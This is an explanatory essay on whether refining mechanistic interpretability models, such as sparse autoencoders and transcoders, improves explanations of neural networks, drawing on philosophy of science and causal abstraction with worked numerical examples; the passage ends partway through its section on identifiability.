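# Whether refining mechanistic interpretability models improves explanation of what neural networks do

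## What interpretability models are and how they are refined

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by numbers called weights, which come from training on data. Developers design the training process but, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

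No one can take in billions of weights at once, so researchers build a simplified account of the network, called an interpretability model. It might be a list of the patterns the network responds to or a diagram of the parts behind one behaviour. The model is separate from the network and can be wrong about it. Researchers constantly refine their models by adding parts and reducing error, but it is an open question whether the refined versions also explain more.

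Researchers developed the current vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability between 2020 and 2023. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced small groups of connected neurons, which they called circuits, through the image-recognition network InceptionV1. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained miniature networks to show that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to separate these concepts in a small language network, and Cunningham and colleagues independently did the same. Sparse autoencoders adapt sparse coding, a technique that vision scientists applied to natural images in the 1990s.

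### How a transformer computes

ChatGPT, Claude and most other AI assistants run on neural networks called transformers. A transformer language network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token. This list has hundreds of numbers in small networks and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The lists then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 network, has 96 layers.

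Each layer has two components, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, at the word "she", a head might bring in information from a name earlier in the sentence. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a grid of weights to produce a longer list, typically four times as long, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (in the original design, one that turns negative numbers into zero). Each resulting number is the output of one neuron. The MLP then multiplies this longer list by a second grid of weights to get back to the original length.

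Both components add their results to what was already there. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list of numbers that enters layer $\ell$, the list that leaves it is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list after attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. All layers communicate through it, and because it is a sum, a researcher can ask what each component contributed. After the last layer the network converts the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers that the network computes along the way for a given input are its activations.

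Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of prediction error. For each prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average loss over a large body of text measures how badly the network predicts overall.

### Neurons, features and superposition

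Neurons seem like the natural parts of a network to study, but only some are easy to describe. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, but they also discuss one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language network that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a page) and Korean text. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are called polysemantic, and they make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

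Researchers therefore turned from single neurons to features. A feature is a pattern across many activations, usually a direction, meaning a set of neuron activations in fixed proportions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which nothing simpler can replace. On that view, there is a correct list of features for refinement to find. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require only that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on it, and they allow that other structures may represent the same concept equally well. A feature also need not be a straight line. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that a network represented the days of the week in a circle and used that circle to do arithmetic on days.

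The leading explanation of why neurons are polysemantic is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still distinguish the two.

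Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in a toy network. The network compresses a list $x$ of five features into two numbers with $h = Wx$, and is trained to recover the original with $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones at overlapping angles. Overlapping features interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU removes much of the faint activity, so storing extra features is often worth the interference.

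That settles the question only for the toy network, and the researchers who built it wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". For large language networks superposition remains a hypothesis, with evidence on both sides. A small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Their example is a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). Training will therefore push the neuron toward two meanings, even though no features share overlapping directions.

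### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few overlapping features, researchers should be able to separate those features. To do this, they train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They first run text through the network under study and record the activations at one place in it. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons.

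The SAE's encoder takes an activation $x$ and gives every feature in its list a strength of zero or more:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e).$$

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

The matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$ and the directions all start out arbitrary. Training adjusts them to make the following quantity small on average:

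$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. The SAE needs this penalty because it has more features than the activation has numbers, so infinitely many combinations of features could rebuild the same activation. Requiring sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once, picks out one of these combinations. The researcher sets $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, and fixes each direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without increasing sparsity.

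An example with two neurons and three features is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the feature directions are (1, 0) for Arabic script, (−0.6, 0.8) for DNA sequences and (−0.6, −0.8) for Hebrew. The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, all offsets are zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The activation to explain is (2, 0.3).

The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction. Arabic script scores 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 2, DNA scores −1.2 + 0.24 = −0.96, and Hebrew scores −1.2 − 0.24 = −1.44. The ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero, so only the Arabic script feature is active, with strength 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). This matches the first neuron's value and is off by 0.3 on the second, so the squared error is 0.09.

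Adding 2.225 of Arabic script to 0.375 of DNA gives exactly (2, 0.3). But this exact answer has a higher total than the inexact one, and a version that understates the Arabic feature has the lowest total of the three.

| Strengths (Arabic, DNA, Hebrew) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2.225, 0.375, 0 | (2, 0.3) | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
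| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The error therefore comes partly from the training objective, which gives up some accuracy for a shorter description. The third row shows an effect researchers call shrinkage. The penalty applies to the strength of features as well as their number, so training tends to make features appear weaker than they are.

A fourth feature pointing along (2, 0.3) would remove the error and bring the total to about 0.81. The objective has no term for whether that direction represents anything a person could name. In the extreme case, an SAE could be a lookup table with one feature for every activation it had been given, reconstructing each without error using a single feature.

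Training produces unlabelled directions. A person or another AI system then reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a label, such as "Arabic script". For an Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic text made up 0.13 per cent of training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98 per cent at high strengths and 25 per cent at the lowest, so the label fits strong activity much better than weak activity.

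### Ablation and circuits

A feature might match a concept in the text without affecting the network's predictions. Ablation tests for this by switching off or overwriting a part and observing what changes. Bricken and colleagues ran text through the network as far as the MLP, subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution, and then ran the rest of the network, which became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The test has some force because SAE training uses only the activations, not their effect on later parts of the network.

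A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. Its nodes may be neurons, attention heads, whole MLPs or features, and its edges are the paths by which one node affects another. In a simple example, the car detector in InceptionV1 takes input from a wheel feature at the bottom of its field of view and a window feature at the top. Olah and colleagues proposed a demanding test for claims about circuits: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. In language networks, Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a whole task, such as comparing two numbers, from circuits that trace how the network produced one token in response to one prompt.

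All of these are interpretability models in the sense given at the start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formally defines an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler computation built to answer chosen questions about the effects of changes inside the network. A surrogate can work for some questions and fail for others. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Barez and colleagues advise treating an SAE's features as one approximate decomposition among several.

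The gap between the network and the interpretability model also has two sources. The model's numbers may be wrong, as with the missing 0.3, or a feature's label may be wrong even though the numbers are right, as when a feature labeled "Arabic script" also fires weakly on something else. Reconstruction error measures only the error in the numbers.

### Four ways to refine, and three things that may improve

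The most direct way to refine an SAE is to give it more features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs ranging from 512 features, one for each neuron, to 131,072. A larger SAE can make finer distinctions and usually has less reconstruction error.

Better training rules can also reduce error without changing the number of features. Several SAE designs are intended to avoid shrinkage. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is, a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, and a Top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features, commonly 32 to 150. In the worked example, a Top-1 rule would have no penalty pushing the Arabic feature down from 2 to 1.8.

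A third kind of refinement replaces the parts of an interpretability model, as in the move from neurons to SAE features. Another example is the move to transcoders, which approximate an MLP's outputs from its inputs, using sparse features in place of the MLP's neurons. A transcoder therefore describes a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one point.

Researchers can also trace more connections by using a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A circuit diagram can then show the feature's effects across the whole depth of the network. To analyse a prompt, researchers replace the MLPs with these features, keep the attention patterns from the network's own run, and add correction terms for what the features don't explain, so that the activations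 match the original network's exactly.

Any of these changes may improve an interpretability model's fit to the network's activations, which an SAE's objective rewards, or its fit to the network's behaviour. Researchers judge fit to behaviour by replacing parts of the network with the interpretability model and measuring how much the predictions change. Improving one kind of fit may not improve the other. In the worked example, the SAE's reconstruction of the second neuron was off by 0.3. That error has no effect on the network's answer if later layers don't use the neuron, but it may change the answer if they multiply the neuron's value by ten.

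The last thing that may improve is a person's ability to explain and predict what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in roughly this way, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. A close fit is not enough for this, since a perfect copy of the network would match every activation and output without helping anyone understand them. Bricken and colleagues called decomposition into features "simply a means to this end", the end being to understand networks, and said the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the MLP their features accounted for. Barez and colleagues add that SAEs with better scores for error and sparsity do not reliably give better results when researchers use them. Refinement has clearly improved the fit to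 activations, and often the fit to behaviour, but separate evidence is needed to show whether those gains help people explain and predict what the network does.

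## Philosophical arguments on whether more detail explains more

Philosophers of science have long debated whether more detail improves an explanation. Most of their examples come from physics and biology, where no one has a complete description of the thing being explained. Researchers who study neural networks have a complete description because they can read every weight and activation, so several of the arguments turn out differently for neural networks.

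### Mechanisms and relevant detail

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what they do and how they are organised. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Carl Craver places such descriptions on a scale from sketches to ideally complete descriptions. An ideally complete description includes everything relevant to every aspect of the behaviour. A sketch has gaps, and what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "represent" or "activate", sometimes hide them. The sketchiest are phenomenal models, which reproduce a system's inputs and outputs without describing anything that happens in between.

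His main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The impulse is a brief change in voltage across a cell's membrane, which occurs as sodium and potassium ions flow through it. Their equation for the total current is

$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l).$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ change with voltage and time and determine how easily ions cross the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the equations for these variables, and the powers 4 and 3, to fit their measurements. The model predicts the impulse's shape, threshold and speed.

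The expression $m^3h$ suggests a mechanism. Three particles in the membrane must each move to let sodium through, each with probability $m$, while a fourth must not block the way, with probability $h$. Hodgkin and Huxley had this mechanism in mind, but they wrote that the equations' success was no evidence for it, because very different equations would probably have worked as well. Craver agrees that the equations alone do not explain how the membrane changes its permeability. That explanation came when other researchers identified ion channels, the proteins that open and close to let ions through. As late as 1973, scientists at biophysics meetings were asking colleagues to state that the word "channel" implied no mechanism before using it.

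An SAE has much the same limitation as the 1952 equations. It fits recorded activations, but a better fit does not by itself show that the network uses the SAE's features, because a different set of features might fit equally well. Feature labels can also be filler terms. Saying that a feature "represents Arabic script" does not explain how the network detects the script or what it does with the result.

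Even so, a model that can't explain one fact may explain another. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) use the example of the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law helps explain why a balloon popped when someone heated it with a hair dryer, but it can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that they do. Similarly, if ablation shows that a network's prediction of an Arabic letter depends on an active Arabic feature, that feature can explain why the network made the prediction, but not how it recognises Arabic.

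Critics charge mechanists with believing that every further detail improves an explanation, and object that scientists usually leave most details out. That belief may seem to follow if the discovery of ion channels turned a model into an explanation. But Craver had already written that an ideally complete description would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". In 2020 he and David Kaplan replied more fully that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the question, which must ask why one thing happened rather than another. *Compare and Contrast* (Kohár and Krickel, 2020) discusses this reply.

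Suppose a network predicts "she". To explain why it predicted "she" rather than "he", a researcher needs to find the parts that make one pronoun more likely than the other. Parts that detect that some pronoun should come next are irrelevant, because they raise the probability of both equally. They become relevant if the question is why the network predicted "she" rather than "the".

Kohár and Krickel think the reply needs changes. One problem they name is that it multiplies mechanisms. In a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prediction has 49,999 contrasts, and each contrast may involve different parts. They also say that it remains unclear how to determine relevance for a contrast within the mechanistic framework, and that the original charge can be raised again in a "vertical" form, as a demand for ever lower levels of detail. They offer answers to both challenges. In a network,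 the levels at least stop at single multiplications and additions, though no one can follow an explanation at that level.

The reply shows that mechanists aren't committed to the claim that all detail helps. But it offers little support for refining an SAE by lowering its average error, because an average over billions of activations isn't tied to any contrast. A researcher who adds 10,000 features still has to state a question and show which of those features affect the answer.

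### How omitting detail can add information

Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, starts with two examples, one where less detail seems to make a better explanation and one where more detail does. A one-inch square peg won't go through a round hole one inch across, and its shape seems to explain this better than the position of every molecule. But "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" seems a better explanation than "Socrates died because he drank poison".

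Bradley's solution is to divide an explanation into a basis, which states what happened, and a link, which connects it to the result. Both should be as informative as possible. One statement is more informative than another if it entails the other but isn't entailed by it. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. "Bob coughed" is a more informative basis than "someone coughed". But "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is a more informative link than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers everyone. The best explanation therefore names Bob in the basis and leaves him out of the link.

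The same division implies that splitting a feature helps only when the new features have different effects. Suppose a larger SAE replaces an Arabic feature with one for news in Arabic and one for religious texts in Arabic. If both have the same effect on the network's predictions, two separate links add nothing to a single link for Arabic. If their effects differ, the single link was vague or false, and splitting it adds information.

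Bradley also criticises links built on functional terms, which define something by what it does. "Poison causes death" is weaker than "cyanide causes death" if "poison" just means whatever harms living things. Explaining a network's answer of "Paris" by citing "the feature that makes the network say Paris" has the same problem.

Logical strength can't be all that makes an explanation good, however. "Bob coughed on a Tuesday in brown shoes" is stronger than "Bob coughed" but explains the conductor's annoyance no better. If only strength mattered, the best basis for explaining any output would be a list of every activation in the network. Bradley allows that explanations may have other virtues, and at least one is needed to rule out such a list. Links must also be true, and a broad link may hold only some of the time. For example, the link between the Arabic feature and Arabic text is reliable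 only when the feature is strongly active.

### Three kinds of idealisation

Interpretability models distort the networks they describe as well as leaving out detail. An SAE treats every activation as if it were a sum of a few features. Philosophers call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg distinguished Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealisation. Each leads to a different expectation about refining an SAE.

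A scientist who uses Galilean idealisation simplifies a problem to make it manageable and plans to put the complications back later. Weisberg wrote that its ultimate goal is "complete representation" (quoted in Luo and Chua, 2026, *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*). If an SAE is this kind of model, its error is a temporary flaw, and every larger and more accurate SAE is an advance. But the network is already its own complete representation, and researchers have had it from the start.

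Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, illustrates it with the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they didn't interact. Physicists can add terms for the interactions, but at low pressure and high temperature those terms contribute almost nothing. The simpler law shows that interactions don't matter under those conditions, which is harder to see from the more accurate equation. On the minimalist view, a larger SAE should help until it includes the features that make a difference to the behaviour. Adding more features after that would reduce the error but make the explanation worse. This gives researchers a stopping point only if a short list of difference-makers exists, and there may not be one for a behaviour that depends on thousands of small contributions.

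In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several incompatible models of the same thing because each is useful for a different purpose, and they don't expect to find a single best one. On this approach, researchers would keep using both small and large SAEs, and a new SAE would not make the others obsolete.

Pluralism is reasonable when the models answer different questions, but it can also be used to excuse a contradiction. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that explained how the same network performs the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. A pluralist has to say which question each account answers, because if both are meant to describe the steps the network takes, at least one is wrong.

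### Checking an idealisation

A distorted model can support true conclusions, but a scientist needs some reason to trust it. Luo and Chua argue that it is enough to show that the model is close, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic, and they describe three ways to do this. They don't require scientists to remove every distortion and recover the full representation because, they argue, physicists never have a full representation to recover.

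Intra-model checks vary a parameter. The ideal gas law $PV = nRT$ ignores both the attraction between molecules and the space they take up. The van der Waals equation adds a constant for each:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT.$$

As $a$ and $b$ go to zero, this becomes the ideal gas law. Comparing the two shows that the simpler law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature.

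A researcher can vary an SAE's sparsity penalty $\lambda$ in the same way. In the earlier example with features for Arabic, DNA and Hebrew, the lowest total at $\lambda = 0.4$ used Arabic alone, with strength 1.8. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the lowest total uses Arabic at 2.1 and DNA at 0.25, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the strengths approach 2.225 and 0.375. The conclusion that Arabic is strongly active holds at all these values of $\lambda$, but the conclusion that DNA is absent holds only when $\lambda$ is at least 0.3. Varying $\lambda$ can't establish that DNA is really present, though, because the small value on the second neuron might be noise.

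An inter-model check tests whether models with different assumptions give the same result. The first exact models of black holes assumed a high degree of symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved, with different mathematics and without the symmetry, that singularities arise under much more general conditions. For interpretability, this suggests looking for a feature with methods that make different assumptions. Agreement between two SAEs with the same sparsity penalty is weaker evidence, because the penalty could have produced the same mistake in both.

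Scientists can also compare an idealised model with measurements, which interpretability researchers can get from ablation. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, with a fixed nucleus and an electron in a definite orbit, closely predicted the measured value of the Rydberg constant, which governs the wavelengths of light hydrogen emits. But physicists later abandoned Bohr's model, so accurately predicting one quantity doesn't prove that a model's parts are real.

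Luo and Chua justify relaxed standards by the lack of a full representation. That justification doesn't apply to a neural network, because researchers can compare an interpretability model with the network at any point they choose. However, they have no independent list of the right features, and they can't always remove one distortion at a time. An SAE assumes that features are directions, that few are active at once and that they add up, and changing any of these assumptions changes what counts as a feature. Luo and Chua also point out that an idealised model may remain the better explanation even after a more realistic one has justified it, so a successful check is not by itself a reason to adopt the more detailed model.

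### The full trace

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the extreme case of a detailed explanation, which they call the straightforward explanation. For any network $f$ and input $x$, a researcher can write down every step of the calculation that leads to the output $y$. The result contains no errors and amounts to a formal proof that $f(x) = y$, yet it gives a reader almost no insight into why the network behaves as it does.

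They explain what is wrong with it by listing explanatory virtues, which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. The list combines Bayesian probability with the work of the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Carl Hempel and the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation must also describe a causal chain from input to output, which the full trace does.

| Virtue | What it requires | Does the full trace have it? |
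|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the observed data probable | Yes |
| Descriptiveness | Accounts for each observation taken singly | Yes |
| Co-explanation | Accounts for observations jointly, beyond what it does for each | No |
| Precision | Rules out many possible observations | Yes |
| Power | Rules out possibilities for single observations | Yes |
| Unification | Connects different possible observations | No |
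| Prior probability | Draws on background knowledge | No |
| Consistency | Contains no contradiction | Yes |
| Simplicity | Has few entities or a short description | No |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts data not available when it was made | No |
| Falsifiability | Makes testable predictions | Yes |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse if someone alters it slightly | No |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles | No |

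Several of the virtues have formulas. The co-explanation of an explanation $E$ for observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose an explanation gives each of two outputs a probability of one half but implies that they always occur together. The pair then has a probability of one half, compared with one quarter if the outputs were independent, so the co-explanation is ln 2, or about 0.69. A full trace treats each input separately, so its co-explanation is zero.

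An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score, defined as log accuracy minus complexity. If a new feature raises log accuracy by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to describe, the score falls by 7 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues of an explanation, and the full trace has none of them.

The verdict on fruitfulness depends on the example chosen. A trace of one calculation doesn't predict the next, but a copy of the network's weights, with instructions for running them, predicts every future output perfectly. The copy can also be used to work out what the network would do under any other conditions, and Craver prefers mechanisms to phenomenal models because they make this possible. The copy still fails as an explanation because it is too long and complicated for anyone to grasp. The case against unlimited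 detail therefore rests mainly on simplicity and human limits.

Simplicity is also the hardest of the virtues to defend as evidence that an explanation is true. Training rewards a network for good predictions, and nothing guarantees that it makes them in a simple way. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. A true explanation of such a network would be long. They also consider it an open question how to measure simplicity in interpretability, so two researchers using the framework could rank the same explanations differently.

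The framework does identify a weakness in how researchers refine SAEs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that adding features without a clear justification makes an explanation ad hoc, like a theory patched whenever the data disagree with it. Some features help reconstruct activations but barely affect the network's output, so researchers could change them freely without making predictions about its behaviour less accurate. This criticism is fair when researchers add features only to lower reconstruction error, but not when the new features predict the network's behaviour on text that wasn't used to choose them.

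One remedy is to judge an SAE by the length, in bits, of the description it gives, so that each added feature counts against it. Another approach, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some level. A better explanation guarantees a higher level with a shorter proof. Running the network on every input, which amounts to the full trace, gives the best guarantee but takes the most computation. Compact proofs measure both accuracy and simplicity, but no one yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks.

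### When a false model of a network explains it

If idealised models can explain gases, they may also be able to explain networks. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, makes this argument about an older family of methods that build a second, simpler model to account for a network's decisions. One of them, LIME, fits a linear equation to the network's behaviour around a single decision. For a rejected loan, its output might list the applicant's high debt as the main reason.

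Critics call such accounts rationalisations. They argue that the simpler system can't provide much understanding of the network because it computes a different function and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. Biologists use a model from game theory to explain why vampire bats share food. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, both false of bats, but it still shows how sharing can spread. Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation: it makes the model simple enough to understand, it marks factors that make no difference, and it directs attention to one causal pattern.

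This refutes the claim that a false model can never explain, but as Sullivan points out, it doesn't show that any particular model succeeds. Her example of failure is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The simplification was deliberate, but it overstated farms' share of the pollution, which was what people wanted to know. The modellers later removed it.

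Sullivan proposes tests for telling the two apart. For a network $b$ and a simpler model $e$, the map test requires that $b(x) = e(x)$ for every input $x$. The elimination test requires that removing any set of factors $e$ marks as irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged. A probabilistic version of either test requires its condition to hold with a probability above some threshold. LIME and a related method, SHAP, fall short of the map test. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the network only about 85 per cent of the time. Other researchers built systems in which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the factor that mattered most.

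Both tests apply to SAEs. The usual measure of an SAE's fit to behaviour is a form of the map test. For the elimination test, researchers ablate everything the interpretability model leaves out. They must ablate these parts in combination as well as singly, because a network may have two parts that can each compensate for the loss of the other. Just 20 supposedly irrelevant parts have more than a million combinations, so in practice researchers can test only a sample.

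A full trace passes both tests, since it matches every output and marks nothing as irrelevant. The tests can detect a deceptive explanation but can't show that an accurate one is worth having. Sullivan's framework therefore starts with the purpose of the explanation. An SAE accurate enough to steer a network's tone may be too crude to guarantee that the network never produces a dangerous answer.

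### One correct account, and a complete map of features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in their companion paper that each network has one correct explanation, which would give refinement a clear goal. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the activations at each layer. On this view, an explanation should describe the network's own computation over the concepts it has learned.

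Their argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism. According to that defence, it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so much while being entirely wrong about the world, so the best theories are probably close to the truth. Networks also predict new data very well, so their internal representations probably correspond to real things. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and holds up when the researcher intervenes on them, it is probably close to the network's computation.

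This gives some reason to think that networks contain structure worth finding, but no reason to think that only one description of it is correct. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted the nerve impulse very well, but they said that other equations would probably have done the same. Two sets of features can likewise predict the same activations, and some ways of decomposing a network provably have no unique answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do and already understands. They also warn that a maximally precise explanation would capture a lot of noise. These points fit better with several good explanations at different levels of detail than with a single endpoint for refinement.

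Even a unique and complete list of a network's features might not bring understanding. Fleisher argues that a network would remain partly opaque even if researchers knew what every unit contributed and which features of the world it tracked, because those features are likely to be too complex for people to make sense of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability also needs general principles about how networks learn and compute. They compare a researcher who catalogues every feature in a network to a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact.

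Fleisher's argument depends on an empirical claim, and it is weaker for networks whose important features turn out to be easy to describe, as the Arabic feature was. The beetle comparison is a good objection to a bare list of features, but not to a map that also includes the connections between them, because that map would describe how they interact. The objection to the map would again be its size. But a catalogue too large for anyone to read can still be useful. A researcher can look up whether a network has a feature for a certain kind of software bug, then use ablation to find out what that feature does, without understanding the rest of the network.

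## Mathematical results on whether a network has one correct decomposition

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Several recent papers examine whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense, and for the tests researchers now use, they mostly are not. This matters because if a network had one correct decomposition, and only that decomposition could pass the test, then every refinement that scored better would probably be progress.

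### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a precise account of what it takes for a simple algorithm to explain a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the algorithm and the network as lists of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables. A researcher matches every variable in the algorithm with a part of the network and chooses a mapping $\tau$ that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values. The algorithm explains the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always give the same result:

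$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $N_i$ is the network after a change $i$, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching change.

The usual change is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation of one part. The researcher then runs it on another input, the base, while holding that part at the recorded value, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines interchange-intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree. For $n$ possible inputs it is

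$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\left[A_s(b) = N_s(b)\right],$$

where $A_s(b)$ and $N_s(b)$ are the outputs on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$.

A network with two neurons can show how the test works. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. The neurons are $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, the output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, and any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

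One candidate algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", then answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. A researcher can match "a or b" with $h_1$ and "a and b" with $h_2$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping "a and b" makes it true in the algorithm, so the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the network, the same swap changes $h_2$ to 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. The algorithm and the network agree for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, whichever variable the researcher swaps.

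An alternative algorithm copies $a$ into a variable $v$ and outputs 1 if $v$ differs from $b$. It also computes XOR correctly on every input. But if the researcher matches $v$ with $h_1$, the algorithm and the network give the same output on only 9 of the 16 swaps. With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), for example, the algorithm outputs 0 while the network outputs 1. Researchers can therefore use interchange interventions to reject an explanation that predicts every ordinary output correctly.

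### Small networks with thousands of explanations

More than one explanation can remain after some wrong ones are rejected. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each neuron in those circuits, and found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit.

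They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that matched each algorithm's variables. One algorithm combines "a or b" with "not both", and the other combines "a but not b" with "b but not a". They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

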